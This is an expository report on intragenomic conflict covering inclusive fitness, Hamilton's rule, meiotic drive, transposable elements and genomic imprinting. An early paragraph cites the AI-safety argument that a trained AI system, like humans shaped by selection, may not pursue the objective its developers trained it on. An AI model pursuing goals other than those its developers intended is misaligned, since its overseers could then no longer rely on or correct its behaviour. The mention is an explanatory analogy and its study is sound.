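# Intragenomic conflict and whether organisms have a single selected objective

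## Inclusive fitness, fair inheritance and the question they raise

Intragenomic conflict occurs when different genes in one body would leave the most copies under different values of the same trait, or under different patterns of inheritance. Most genes in an animal or plant spread by helping the whole body survive and reproduce, and biologists have long described organisms as though natural selection had shaped them to maximise one quantity. Since 1964 the usual candidate has been inclusive fitness, which counts an individual's effects on its own reproduction and on that of its relatives, weighting each effect by relatedness. Genes that spread at the expense of others in the same body cast doubt on this description, because there may be no single quantity that tracks the success of every gene.

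The doubt also bears on an argument about artificial intelligence. Writers on AI safety often argue that selection optimised humans for a simple target, inclusive fitness, but that humans mostly pursue other things (contraception is the usual example). They conclude that a trained AI system may likewise fail to pursue the objective its developers trained it on.

### Genes and the lottery of meiosis

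Gardner and Ubeda (2017), who set out a general theory of intragenomic conflict, use "gene" to mean a physical stretch of nucleic acid, usually DNA, that is capable of some function. They distinguish it from an allele, one of the variant forms a gene can take, and from a locus, the place where the gene sits. Two brothers may have the same allele at the same locus but have inherited it from different parents.

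Genes lie along chromosomes, long molecules of DNA that in most animals come in pairs, one from the mother and one from the father. Humans have 23 pairs. In 22 of them the two members match in both sexes, and biologists call these chromosomes autosomes. The remaining pair is the sex chromosomes, two Xs in most females and an X and a Y in most males.

An animal with two copies of each autosomal gene puts only one of them into each egg or sperm. Meiosis, the cell division that halves the set, is fair at nearly every locus, in that the copies from the animal's own mother and father each have a one-half chance of reaching any given offspring. This is Mendel's first law, and it holds at most loci in most of the sexual species in which researchers have measured it. A parent of ten will pass a given copy to five of them on average, but sometimes to three or eight.

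Where inheritance is fair, a gene cannot spread by raising its chance of being passed to each offspring. It can spread by increasing the number of offspring produced by the organism that carries it, or by other organisms that carry copies of it.

### What Hamilton defined

The British biologist W. D. Hamilton (1964) began *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I* by noting that existing mathematical models of selection could explain almost no trait that lowers its bearer's own reproduction. They could explain parental care, because a parent that spends effort on its young may leave more surviving offspring. Hamilton observed that offspring are only one kind of relative that can share an individual's genes, and that a full brother or sister is exactly as likely as a son or daughter to have a copy of a given gene.

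He therefore proposed a new quantity, inclusive fitness. It starts with the number of adult offspring an individual produces, excluding the effects of help and harm from others. To this it adds the individual's effects on its neighbours' reproduction, each multiplied by a coefficient of relationship. The coefficient is one for a clone, one-half for a full sibling, one-quarter for a half-sibling, one-eighth for a cousin, and zero for anyone whose relationship is negligible.

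Suppose that helping is rare in a population of birds. One bird raises five chicks, two of which survive only because her sister brought food. She also helps her brother raise three more chicks than he otherwise would. Her inclusive fitness is 5 − 2 + (½ × 3), or 4.5. The two chicks her sister saved count toward the sister's inclusive fitness, at half value.

The subtraction is meant to count each offspring only once, but biologists still argue about it. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, give the case of species in which young adults delay breeding to help raise others' offspring and later receive help themselves. Crediting a helper with both the help it gave and the help it received overestimates the advantage of helping. Fromhage and Jennions (2019), in *The Strategic Reference Gene*, would drop the subtraction. They define an organism's inclusive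 fitness as all of its offspring plus its weighted effects on relatives, a version often called "folk" inclusive fitness. Wild and West reply that this version does not by itself predict the direction of selection, and that its proponents have misread the original definition. They say the subtraction covers only the help or harm by which an individual's surroundings differ from the population average, and leaves the ordinary social environment in place. Wild and West seem right about double counting, and this report uses "inclusive fitness" to mean Hamilton's quantity. Both sides agree on the weights, which are the part of the definition that bears on intragenomic conflict.

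### Relatedness and Hamilton's rule

Relatedness, written *r*, is the value of another individual's reproduction as a way of passing on copies of one's genes. Hamilton calculated it from ancestry. At any autosomal locus, a relative may share two, one or none of one's genes by descent from the same ancestral copies, and *r* is the probability of sharing two plus half the probability of sharing one. Without inbreeding, full siblings share both genes with probability ¼ and exactly one with probability ½, so *r* is ¼ + ¼, or ½. Meiosis gives the same answer more directly. A gene in one sibling came from one of the two parents, and that parent had a ½ chance of passing the same copy to the other sibling.

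Strangers count for zero, even though members of a species have nearly all their DNA in common, because *r* measures similarity beyond the population's average. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, set an individual's relatedness to itself at one and to a randomly chosen member of the population at zero. Helping a random member adds copies of alleles in the proportions the population already has, so those proportions don't change. Hamilton called this part of an action's effect the diluting effect. It can alter how fast gene frequencies change, but the direction of change depends only on the part that falls on shared copies.

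From here it is a short step to the inequality that biologists call Hamilton's rule. Let an act cost the actor *c* offspring and bring a relative *b* extra offspring. Selection favours the act if

*rb* > *c*.

If an animal gives up one offspring so that its full sister can raise three more, *rb* is ½ × 3 = 1.5, which exceeds the cost of 1, so selection favours the sacrifice. Counting gene copies shows why. An offspring has a one-half chance of inheriting any particular gene in the animal, so giving one up loses half a copy on average. The sister has that gene with probability one-half and passes it to each of her offspring with probability one-half, so each extra niece or nephew is worth a quarter of a copy. Three are worth three-quarters, a net gain of a quarter of a copy. With only two extra offspring, the gain would exactly equal the loss, which is why Hamilton remarked that in his model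 world everyone will give up their life to save "more than two brothers", or more than four half-brothers or eight first cousins.

*The inclusive fitness controversy* describes Hamilton's rule as a statistical result about a population and inclusive fitness as a causal property of one organism. Levin and Grafen list the assumptions Hamilton made to get from the first to the second: two copies of each gene on autosomes, no inbreeding, a single bout of reproduction in a lifetime, and weak selection. The simple form of the rule also requires the effects of different social acts to add up, so that help from two neighbours is worth twice as much as help from one. Even within his model, Hamilton proved that average inclusive fitness rises only for cases where individuals benefit their neighbours. For cases where they harm their neighbours, he could show that gene frequencies initially change in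 the direction that raises average inclusive fitness, but not that they avoid overshooting the point where it is highest. Whether selection in general maximises anything remains disputed.

### What "objective" means here

Hamilton concluded from this only that organisms should evolve so that each *appears* to be trying to maximise its inclusive fitness. In the companion paper, *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II* (1964), he wrote that an individual "will seem to value" its neighbours' fitness against its own according to their relatedness. The mathematics does not require the animal to know who its cousins are, or to want anything.

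"Objective" and "agent" have the same status throughout what follows. To say that an organism has inclusive fitness as its objective is to predict that, of the forms a trait could feasibly take, the species will tend to show the one that gives the highest inclusive fitness. The quantity in such a prediction is called a maximand. A bacterium can have a maximand, and so can a person who cares about something else entirely.

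Biologists extend the analogy to genes, with the same reservation. Gardner and Ubeda write of a gene's "agenda" but immediately add that scraps of nucleic acid don't literally have agendas. Genes with higher inclusive fitness leave more copies, so the genes that accumulate in a population are those whose effects look like a strategy for leaving copies.

Some geneticists would rather avoid the analogy. Ågren and Patten (2022), in *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing*, recount how the population geneticist Brian Charlesworth praised a 2006 book on selfish genes but objected that genes do not "want" anything, since evolution is a mechanical change in the frequencies of genetic variants. Ågren and Patten agree that such language can mislead. They propose using it to find out where selection is acting, then checking the result with an explicit genetic model. This seems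 sensible. If a statement about an organism's objective is shorthand for a statement about which genes spread, then whether the organism has a single objective is a question about those genes that can be answered by calculation.

### Why equal prospects give one objective

Gardner and Ubeda define a gene's inclusive-fitness effect by imagining that the gene has full control of some trait. A change in the trait would alter the reproduction of certain individuals, including the gene's own carrier. The inclusive-fitness effect is the sum of these gains and losses, each multiplied by the gene's relatedness to the individual affected. If the total is positive, selection on that gene favours the change. A second gene in the same body must have the same total if its gains, losses and relatednesses are the same.

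Under fair inheritance this holds across the autosomes. Hamilton noted that the probability of sharing a gene with a given relative is the same at every autosomal locus. Suppose an animal must choose between raising two offspring and helping its full sister to raise five more. For a gene at any of these loci, whatever trait it affects, raising offspring yields an expected 1 copy and helping yields 1.25. A mutation at any of these loci that made the animal more likely to help would therefore tend to spread, and later mutations elsewhere could refine the behaviour without reversing it. The animal's options rank in the same order for every autosomal gene, so biologists can ascribe that one ranking to the animal.

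The agreement holds only on average because, after meiosis, a particular sister has copies of some of the animal's genes and not others, and only the genes she has can benefit from her success. This causes no conflict as long as a gene's effects cannot depend on whether she has it. Hamilton considered an exception in which a gene or tight cluster of genes produces a visible mark, the ability to notice it in others, and a tendency to help those who have it. Richard Dawkins later pictured the mark as a green beard. Such a gene would be closely related to every bearded stranger, while most of the genome would be no more related to that stranger than to any other stranger.

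This is why the source of relatedness matters. Hamilton defined *r* by genealogy, but, as Birch and Okasha (2015) explain, current usage lets it cover any relevant genetic similarity between actor and recipient, including similarity due to green-beard genes. Only common ancestry produces this similarity at all loci together. *Adaptation and Inclusive Fitness* (2013) emphasizes common ancestry because it unites the interests of genes across the genome, which allows complex adaptations built from many genes to evolve. Levin and Grafen point out that, in practice, a field biologist can usually rely on a family tree, because relatedness by pedigree aligns the genes' interests.

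The cells of one body work together because they are clones. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* observes that, mutations aside, cells that build the body and cells that make eggs or sperm have wholly coinciding interests. But clonality does not remove intragenomic conflict, which arises between genes within each cell, so the unity of the body still needs the argument above.

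### When the prospects differ

Sex chromosomes are enough to make selection favour different behaviour for different genes in the same individual. Gardner and Ubeda consider a male who can help his mother's other offspring, in a species where females mate with so many males that these siblings have different fathers. An autosomal gene in him has a one-half chance of having come from his mother, and if it did, each sibling has a one-half chance of sharing it. If it came from his father, no sibling shares it by descent, so its relatedness to them is one-quarter. A gene on his X chromosome can only have come from his mother, so its relatedness to them is one-half.

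If the help costs him one offspring, selection on his X-linked genes favours helping whenever the siblings gain more than two, while selection on his autosomal genes favours it only if they gain more than four. Selection on both sets of genes favours helping when the gain is five and opposes it when the gain is one and a half. Between two and four, Hamilton's rule gives opposite results for the two sets. A difference in relatedness therefore creates conflict only over a particular range of costs and benefits, and how often real organisms fall in that range is an empirical matter.

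Mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, have a few genes of their own, and these differ more sharply. In most animals they pass only from mothers to offspring, so a male's offspring do not carry his copies into the next generation.

Theorists disagree about whether an organism has a single objective when its genes do not share the same prospects. Some give each gene its own objective. Others keep a single objective for the organism, arguing that the many genes with shared prospects will generally suppress the few that gain at their expense. Still others deny that selection maximises anything.

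Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, describe the conflicting evidence on this question as a contradiction between two successful branches of biology. Research on animal behaviour has explained much about foraging, parental care and cooperation by assuming that individuals act as if to maximise their fitness. But research on genomes has found that organisms from bacteria to complex animals carry selfish genetic elements, stretches of DNA that increase their own transmission at the expense of other genes in the same organism. The contradiction is clearest in the ratio of sons to daughters. Models of fitness-maximising individuals account for a wide range of the sex ratios seen in nature, but biologists have also reported many genes that spread by pushing the ratio away from the individual's optimum.

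## Meiotic drive and other genes that bias their own inheritance

In the 1920s, the geneticist S. Gershenson caught male fruit flies near Moscow, some of which fathered almost only daughters. Through crosses, he traced the effect to a gene on the X chromosome. When a male carried this gene, his sperm with a Y chromosome hardly ever fertilised an egg. *Meiotic drive mechanisms* (Courret, Chang and colleagues, 2019) treats his report as the first documented case of meiotic drive, in which one copy of a gene, called a driver, reaches more than half of a carrier's offspring.

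*The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* (Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two broad strategies among selfish genetic elements, one of which is drive. Drivers disable or outcompete the eggs, sperm or spores that lack them. Transposable elements insert extra copies of themselves elsewhere in the genome, so that more of the carrier's offspring inherit at least one. Genes that pass only through mothers, such as those in mitochondria, can gain without either strategy when a body makes fewer sons or less pollen.

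### When a costly driver spreads

Most known drivers harm their carriers. Scott and West model how much harm a driver can do and still spread. A heterozygote, which has the driver on one chromosome and an ordinary copy on the partner chromosome, passes the driver to a share (1 + *t*)/2 of its offspring, where *t* runs from 0 (fair inheritance) to 1 (every offspring gets it). The driver is dominant, so one copy is enough to produce its full effects, which cut a carrier's number of offspring from 1 to 1 − *c*.

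While the driver is rare, nearly every carrier is a heterozygote. Its offspring fall in number by a factor of 1 − *c*, but the driver's share of them rises by a factor of 1 + *t*. The number of driver copies therefore multiplies each generation by (1 − *c*)(1 + *t*), which is greater than one when

*t*(1 − *c*) > *c*.

The left side is the driver's gain from reaching offspring that would not have inherited it under fair inheritance, and the right side is its loss from the offspring that were never born. A driver that reaches 90% of a heterozygote's offspring (*t* = 0.8) and reduces every carrier's fitness by 30% (*c* = 0.3) multiplies by 0.7 × 1.8 = 1.26 each generation while rare, or about tenfold in ten generations.

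The driver spreads until no ordinary copy remains, a state geneticists call fixation. Its transmission advantage has then vanished, but every individual is 30% less fit than its ancestors were. An ordinary copy that reappears by mutation cannot spread, because its carriers still have one copy of the driver. The driver's harm is dominant, so they suffer the full loss of fitness, and they pass the ordinary copy to only a tenth of their offspring. Selection at this one locus has lowered the population's average fitness throughout the driver's spread.

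Under this condition, even a driver that reaches every offspring cannot spread from rarity if it reduces its carriers' number of offspring by half or more. Most known drivers also work in only one sex, so about half their copies are in bodies that pass them to only half the offspring. If the driver in the example worked only in males but harmed both sexes, *t* would average 0.4, its copies would multiply by 0.7 × 1.4 = 0.98, and it would slowly disappear.

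Geneticists seldom detect a driver that has reached fixation. Presgraves and colleagues describe three fates for a driver that survives its first few generations. Some drivers stall at an intermediate frequency, often because individuals with two copies are sterile or die. Others persist without effect because suppressors elsewhere in the genome silence them. Drivers that reach fixation can't be detected by crosses within the population, since no ordinary copies remain, and show up only when someone crosses the population with one that never had the driver. The known cases are therefore biased towards drivers that are still active and have conspicuous effects.

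### Killing rival sperm and spores

Killing rival sperm does not by itself make a driver spread. Suppose a driver kills every sperm that lacks it. Its share of the male's sperm rises from half to all, but he has only half as many sperm. If his offspring fell in proportion, *c* would be ½ and *t* would be 1, and a rare driver would multiply by ½ × 2 = 1, so its frequency would not change. The driver gains only to the extent that the surviving sperm fertilise eggs the dead ones would otherwise have fertilised. This can happen because males usually make far more sperm than they need.

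Segregation Distorter, or *SD*, is a set of linked genes on the second chromosome of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. The driver is a shortened duplicate of *RanGAP*, a gene whose protein helps control what enters and leaves the cell nucleus. Courret and colleagues explain that the normal protein stays outside the nucleus, whereas the shortened one lacks an export signal and builds up inside, where it probably disrupts this transport. *SD* disables sperm that carry many copies of a repeated DNA sequence called *Responder*. Edvalson, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Disruption of small RNAs and mechanistic variation in Segregation Distorter* that chromosomes with fewer than 100 repeats are immune, those with roughly 300 to 1,500 are sensitive, and those with more than about 2,000 are extremely sensitive. In sensitive sperm, the DNA fails to compact properly as the cell matures.

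*SD* chromosomes have an insensitive version of *Responder*, so the sperm that inherit the driver survive. During meiosis, paired chromosomes swap segments, a process called recombination. A swap that joined the driver to a sensitive *Responder* would produce a chromosome that destroys the sperm carrying it. Most *SD* chromosomes have inversions, which are reversed segments that suppress such swaps.

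Nobody yet knows how the driver acts on the repeats. Edvalson and colleagues studied two *SD* chromosomes with the same driver but different inversions. In flies with one of them, the testes had too few of the small RNA molecules made from *Responder*, and increasing *Responder* RNA weakened the drive. They found neither effect with the other chromosome, so the same driver may work in more than one way.

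In *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*, Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025) found that males with one *SD* chromosome and no suppressor passed it to all their offspring. But these males had only 104 offspring each, compared with 225 for *SD* males in which a gene on the X chromosome blocked the killing. The protected males typically passed *SD* to about 55% of their offspring. An unprotected male therefore left about 104 copies of *SD* and a protected one about 124, so killing did not increase the number of copies passed on in this experiment. The experiment may overstate the loss of offspring, since each male had two females to himself for 12 days and could have run short of sperm. Still, a loss this large helps explain why *SD* stays below 10% in each population even though it occurs worldwide. Chang and colleagues attribute the low frequency to widespread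 suppressors together with the harm *SD* does.

The *t* haplotype of the house mouse impairs competing sperm instead of killing them. A haplotype is a set of gene variants that offspring inherit together, and this one fills about a third of chromosome 17. *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element* puts its age at 1.5 to 2 million years. Winkler and Lindholm (2022), in *A meiotic driver alters sperm form and function in house mice*, describe it as a poison and an antidote. The products of at least four driver genes spread to all developing sperm through their shared cytoplasm. These products overactivate an enzyme that affects swimming, so sperm with the ordinary chromosome swim poorly. The haplotype also includes its own version of the enzyme, which stays in the sperm that inherit the haplotype and largely restores their swimming.

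Lindholm, Musolf and colleagues (2013), in *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse*, bred descendants of wild Swiss mice with and without *t*. Carrier males mated to ordinary females passed *t* to 89.7% of 175 offspring. Carrier females mated to ordinary males passed it to 51.8% of 203, which is within sampling error of the fair 50%. When both parents were carriers, litters were about 40% smaller. Scars in the uterus showed that these females had started with as many embryos as the others but lost more of them before birth. The extra deaths were among embryos with two copies of *t*, which carries a recessive mutation that is lethal only when inherited from both parents.

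If those deaths were *t*'s only disadvantage, and carrier females passed it to half their offspring, the proportion of adults carrying it would settle at 1 − √(1/*m* − 1), where *m* is the share of offspring to which carrier males pass it. That proportion is two-thirds when *m* is 0.9. In the barn where Lindholm and colleagues followed the wild mice, more than half the adult males were carriers. But Presgraves and colleagues give a range of 0 to about 30% across populations, so *t* must usually have some further disadvantage.

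One such disadvantage arises when a female mates with both an ordinary male and a carrier. If half the carrier's sperm are useless, he should father a third of the litter. Winkler and Lindholm cite experiments in which carriers fathered only 13% or 24%, depending on the variant of *t*. Even at 24%, the driver would reach about 22% of the litter, less than the 25% expected for a fairly inherited gene in an ordinary male. To find out why carriers do so badly, Winkler and Lindholm compared how sperm from 34 carriers and 46 ordinary males swam. The fastest quarter of a carrier's sperm, which ought to be mostly *t* sperm, swam more slowly than the fastest quarter from ordinary males. The poison therefore seems to damage the driver's own sperm too. This evidence is indirect because no method exists for labelling individual sperm by genotype.

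In fungi, a single gene can both kill spores that lack it and protect those that inherit it. The *Spok* genes of *Podospora* produce a toxin that diffuses into all the spores developing together, and an antidote that stays in the spores that inherited the gene. When a strain with a *Spok* gene mates with one that lacks it, half the spores die and nearly all the survivors have the gene. The *wtf* genes of fission yeast also make a poison and an antidote, and have lasted for more than 100 million years. Killing spores removes potential offspring, whereas sperm are produced in surplus, so the calculation at the start of this discussion applies almost directly to spore killers. A rare spore killer with no other benefit leaves about as many copies as it would have left without killing. It spreads once killers are common enough for the deaths to reduce the number of ordinary copies across the population,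 or if the survivors benefit from the room the dead spores leave.

None of these drivers works by changing how the body behaves. Scott and West point out that *SD* gains by disrupting rival sperm rather than by changing a trait of the fly, and that selection on *SD* itself opposes any harm it does to the fly as a whole. A mutation that improved the fly's foraging would help *SD* chromosomes as much as any others. So conflict over inheritance can reduce an organism's fertility without giving its genes different optima for its foraging, growth or parental care.

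### Reaching the egg instead of the polar body

Meiosis in a female animal produces only one egg. The other products, called polar bodies, are small cells that leave no descendants. A chromosome that ends up in the egg more often than its partner reaches more offspring, without any eggs having to die. Similarly, in flowering plants, only one of the four products of meiosis gives rise to the egg cell.

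In maize, heterozygous mothers pass a variant called abnormal chromosome 10, or Ab10, to about 70 to 83% of their offspring. Ab10 has large blocks of repeated DNA, known as knobs, and genes for kinesins, proteins that move along the fibres that pull chromosomes apart. The kinesins bind to the knobs and drag Ab10 towards the ends of the dividing cell faster than its partner, so it ends up in the egg more often. In the model, *t* is between 0.4 and 0.66 in female meiosis and half that when averaged with male meiosis. A reduction in fitness of some 17 to 25% in every carrier would be enough to stop a driver of that strength. Ab10's known harmful effects occur in plants with two copies, which set less seed and have less viable pollen. Presgraves and colleagues report that only about 6% of maize lines have Ab10.

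Centromeres, the regions where spindle fibres attach to a chromosome, can also drive. In some mouse crosses, the larger centromeres bind more of the attachment proteins and turn towards the egg side. In monkeyflowers, a chromosome with a greatly expanded centromere drives too. Such drive could explain why centromere DNA and the proteins that bind it are among the fastest-evolving parts of many genomes, even though every dividing cell needs working centromeres and both would therefore be expected to change slowly. Centromeres that are larger or bind proteins more strongly would repeatedly gain an advantage in female meiosis, and the proteins would then change in ways that cancel it.

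Routine monitoring of a laboratory mouse colony revealed another female driver. Arora and Dumont (2022), in *Meiotic Drive in House Mice*, describe how one founding strain's version of a stretch of chromosome 2 kept becoming more common because mothers with one copy passed it to more than half their young. The stretch contains a site named *R2d2*, with about 30 copies of a gene called *Cwc22*. The colony also produced mice that had lost most of these copies by chance, and they passed the stretch to the usual half of their young, which is good evidence that the extra copies are needed for the drive. How the copies cause it remains unknown.

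Geneticists have documented very few cases of drive in humans. Arora and Dumont think this may be because drive is hard to detect in people, since human families are too small to reveal a weak bias and errors in genetic data can look like one. But Presgraves and colleagues list humans among the species in which chromosomes formed when two others fuse reach the egg more often than fair inheritance predicts.

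### Sex chromosomes and genes inherited only from mothers

The driving X chromosomes in Gershenson's flies belong to a large class. Presgraves and colleagues count more than 20 independent drivers on the sex chromosomes of *Drosophila* species but only one on an autosome. Some of the gap arises because an excess of daughters is easy to notice, whereas a driver on an autosome may produce no visible sign. But sex chromosomes also suit drivers better. The X and Y barely recombine, so a driver on the X rarely becomes separated from the parts that protect it. They also differ along most of their length, so a driver can attack many sequences that its own chromosome lacks.

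In the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans*, a gene called *Dox* on the X chromosome disrupts the development of sperm that carry a Y, so more than 80% of the affected males' offspring are daughters. *Dox* probably interferes with the packing of DNA in the sperm head. The effect rarely appears in nature because most flies have a suppressor. Such drivers can seriously reduce male fertility. Courret and colleagues report that males with a driving X make about half the normal number of working sperm, and that in several species some of their sons have no Y chromosome and are sterile.

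Unlike *SD*, a driving X skews the sex ratio towards females, and selection also acts on other genes that affect this ratio. Every offspring has one mother and one father, so when sons are scarce, each son leaves more offspring on average than each daughter. In a population that is 80% female, he leaves four times as many. An autosomal gene passes to both sons and daughters, so selection on it favours making more of the scarce sex. A male's X chromosome passes only to his daughters, so his sons do not transmit it, however many offspring they have. The driver therefore keeps its advantage until males run out. Martí and Larracuente (2023), in *Genetic conflict and the origin of multigene families*, note that such a driver can extinguish a population if nothing checks it.

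Drive may have changed how some animals become male or female. Presgraves and colleagues report that in at least five lineages of rodents, a driving Y chromosome coexists with an altered X that causes animals with a Y to develop as females. The altered X offsets the excess of males that the driving Y would otherwise produce.

Mitochondrial genes can benefit at the expense of male function without interfering with meiosis. In many plants whose flowers make both seeds and pollen, some mitochondrial variants prevent the plant from making working pollen, a condition called cytoplasmic male sterility. In most of these species, mitochondria are inherited through seeds but not through pollen. If a plant uses the resources it saves on pollen to make 10% more seeds, its mitochondrial genes reach 10% more offspring. A nuclear gene normally passes on half its copies through pollen, so the plant would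 have to make twice as many seeds to compensate for the loss. When the increase in seeds is above zero but below 100%, selection on mitochondrial genes therefore favors male sterility, while selection on nuclear genes opposes it.

Some bacteria that live inside insect cells pass from mother to offspring in the egg, much as mitochondria do. In certain insects, strains of the bacterium *Wolbachia* kill the sons of the females they infect. Sons cannot pass the bacteria on, and their deaths may leave more food for their sisters, which can. The bacteria have their own genomes, so whether this counts as conflict within one organism depends on whether one treats inherited bacteria as part of the insect.

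### Transposable elements

Many transposable elements carry the gene for an enzyme that cuts them out or copies them, while others depend on enzymes from related elements. Barbara McClintock discovered transposable elements in maize, where one she named *Activator* caused another to break chromosomes and produce mutations. Her findings drew little notice for about 15 years, until other researchers found similar elements in bacteria and fruit flies.

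Copying raises an element's transmission even when meiosis is fair. A parent with a single copy of an element passes it to half its offspring. If the element inserts a second copy on a different chromosome in the cells that form eggs or sperm, each offspring has two independent chances of inheriting it, and three-quarters get at least one copy. The average number of copies per offspring doubles, from one-half to one. An element can therefore spread while harming its carriers, under much the same condition as a driver, with its rate of copying taking the place of *t* in the condition above while the element is rare. The harm occurs when a new copy lands in a working gene or breaks a chromosome.

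Presgraves and colleagues describe transposable elements as the largest single component of many genomes in plants, animals and fungi. Most are parasitic, though some have taken on functions the organism needs. They can also spread quickly. The *P* element, for example, has spread throughout *Drosophila melanogaster* since entering it from another species within about the last hundred years.

Some selfish elements both drive and copy themselves to new sites in the genome. In *Podospora*, two of the *Spok* spore killers sit inside a giant transposable element called *Enterprise*. Once an ordinary driver reaches fixation, it has no competing alleles left to drive against, and it decays as mutations accumulate. A driver that can jump may land at a new site where most chromosomes in the population lack it, and begin to drive again.

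### How much of genome evolution drive explains

In their 2026 review, Presgraves and colleagues argue that drive is common, and that geneticists came to regard it as a curiosity because for a century they found drivers mostly by accident in a few laboratory species. They also argue that past episodes of drive explain many features of genomes that neither benefit to the organism nor random change can easily account for. These include the rapid evolution of genes for meiosis and sperm production, the multiplication of certain genes on the sex chromosomes, and changes in the number and shape of chromosomes. Presgraves and colleagues propose searching genome sequences directly for the marks that drivers leave.

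There is strong evidence that drive is widespread. Breeding experiments have revealed it in plants, fungi, insects, fish and mammals, and geneticists have identified the genes that cause it in several systems. Good evidence also shows that drive has changed the chromosomes on which it occurs. Driving chromosomes in maize, fruit flies, mice and the fungus *Neurospora* have all acquired inversions, and several of the inverted regions have built up harmful mutations, as theory predicts for DNA that seldom recombines. There is also direct evidence of centromere drive in mice and monkeyflowers.

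Their broader historical claims depend more on inference. Drive could help explain why related species differ by inversions that reduce the fertility of heterozygotes, but according to the review, nobody has confirmed this. It could also explain why many mammals have chromosomes that are nearly all of one shape, since female meiosis favours fused chromosomes in some species and unfused ones in others. That account has support in mammals, but the case in flies is weaker. Martí and Larracuente examine genes that have multiplied on both the X and the Y, a pattern that suggests repeated rounds of drive and suppression. They find this pattern in ten of 26 *Drosophila* species from one survey, but say that direct evidence of conflict exists for only a few such systems.

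One successful prediction makes these inferences more credible. In 1992 the geneticist Laurence Hurst proposed that *Stellate*, a gene with many copies on the X chromosome of *Drosophila melanogaster*, was a remnant of a driver. *Stellate* is active in the testes, related sequences on the Y silence it, and males that lack both sets are fertile, so neither seems to benefit the fly. Experiments in 2025 confirmed that *Stellate* distorts the sex ratio when it escapes silencing. Three more recent searches, based on similar clues, have found candidates across fly genomes. None of these new candidates had passed an experimental test when Presgraves and colleagues wrote their review, although they added in revision that one rapidly evolving sperm gene does suppress drive.

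A driver sweeping through a population leaves the same statistical trace in DNA as a gene that spreads because it helps the organism. Presgraves and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that some old drivers may have been mistaken for adaptations and some adaptations for drivers. Breeding tests can separate the two only when the bias is large. A geneticist would have to score about 10,000 offspring to distinguish a driver that reaches 51% of offspring from a gene that reaches 50%, even at two standard errors, and a driver that weak could still spread if it did little harm to the organism. The review calls its conclusion that drive will prove an important force in genome evolution a "hunch". That word seems right for the claim about how much drive has done, though it understates the evidence that drive is common.

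## Genomic imprinting and the conflict between maternal and paternal genes

Meiotic drive biases inheritance but usually creates no conflict between genes over how the body should grow or behave. Genomic imprinting can create such conflict even though an imprinted gene passes to half of an animal's offspring, as Mendel's first law predicts. Selection can favour one growth rate for the genes an animal got from its mother and another for the genes it got from its father.

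A gene is imprinted if its expression (how much of its product the cell makes) depends on which parent it came from. The copy from the mother is the matrigene and the copy from the father is the patrigene. Both copies are active at most loci, but at an imprinted locus one is silent or nearly so. Such loci are rare. Ashbrook and Hager (2013), in *Empirical testing of hypotheses about the evolution of genomic imprinting in mammals*, cite a public catalogue that then listed 111 in mice, well under 1% of mouse genes.

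### How a parent's mark silences a gene

As the cells that produce eggs or sperm (the germ line) develop, they attach chemical tags called methyl groups to particular stretches of DNA, and the male and female germ lines tag different stretches. After fertilisation, dividing cells copy the tags along with the DNA, so the offspring's tissues keep a record of which chromosome came from which parent. In the embryo, the cells that will form the offspring's own eggs or sperm erase these tags, and they later attach new ones according to its sex. So a gene that a man got from his mother is a matrigene in him, but if he passes it on to his daughter, it is a patrigene in her.

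The tag sometimes sits on the active copy of a gene rather than the silent one. Stöger, Kubička and colleagues, in *Maternal-specific methylation of the imprinted mouse Igf2r locus*, found a tag on the active maternal copy of the mouse gene *Igf2r*. Hughes, Surakhy and colleagues (2019), in *Maternal transmission of an Igf2r domain 11*, describe the mechanism. *Igf2r* contains the starting point for an RNA molecule called *Airn*, which silences *Igf2r* on its own chromosome. The maternal tag keeps *Airn* off, so the maternal copy of *Igf2r* stays active.

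A silent copy of a gene is intact and will work if switched on. *Postnatal Survival of Mice with Maternal Duplication of Distal Chromosome 7* describes mice with a broken paternal copy of the growth gene *Igf2*, a defect that normally leaves mice small. When the mice also had an altered control region that activated the maternal copy, they grew to nearly normal weight by six weeks.

An animal with two active copies of a gene is usually protected if one of them is faulty. Imprinting silences one copy and so removes this protection. Biologists have therefore looked for an advantage large enough to outweigh this loss.

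### The kinship theory

The most widely accepted explanation for genomic imprinting is the kinship theory, developed mainly by the evolutionary biologist David Haig. In *Parental antagonism, relatedness asymmetries, and genomic imprinting* (1997), Haig modified inclusive fitness by giving an individual's maternal and paternal genes separate coefficients of relatedness.

If a pregnant mammal will have her next offspring by a different male, her fetus's maternally inherited genes are related to that half-sibling by one-half and its paternally inherited genes by zero. Hamilton's figure of one-quarter for half-siblings is the average of the two, and it applies to genes whose effects do not depend on which parent they came from.

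Suppose the fetus could draw extra nourishment that would eventually let it raise one more offspring, but the half-sibling would then have three fewer. A gene in the fetus gains half a copy on average from the additional offspring. A patrigene loses nothing, so selection on patrigenes favours the extra demand. A matrigene loses a quarter of a copy for each offspring the half-sibling loses, or three-quarters in all, so selection on matrigenes opposes it. Selection would favour the demand in both sets of genes only if the half-sibling lost fewer than two offspring.

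Under lifelong monogamy, the mother's next offspring is a full sibling, so maternal and paternal genes are both related to it by one-half and this conflict disappears. It also disappears if a gene's effects cannot depend on which parent it came from. The germ-line tag makes this dependence possible, and a mutation that makes a gene more active only when it comes from a father can spread without changing its chance of reaching any offspring.

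Haig (2014), in *Coadaptation and conflict, misconception and muddle, in the evolution of genomic imprinting*, distinguishes conflict between maternal and paternal genes from conflict between mothers and fathers, which is easily confused with it. A mother carries genes from her own mother (matrigenes) and her own father (patrigenes), and the two sets can have different optima for how she treats her young. The theory also applies beyond parental care. Faria, Varela and Gardner (2017), in *Sexual selection modulates genetic conflicts and patterns of genomic imprinting*, modelled a species in which males injure females while competing for matings. If sons leave home more often than daughters, a male's matrigenes are more closely related to his neighbours than his patrigenes are, so selection on his matrigenes favours less harm.

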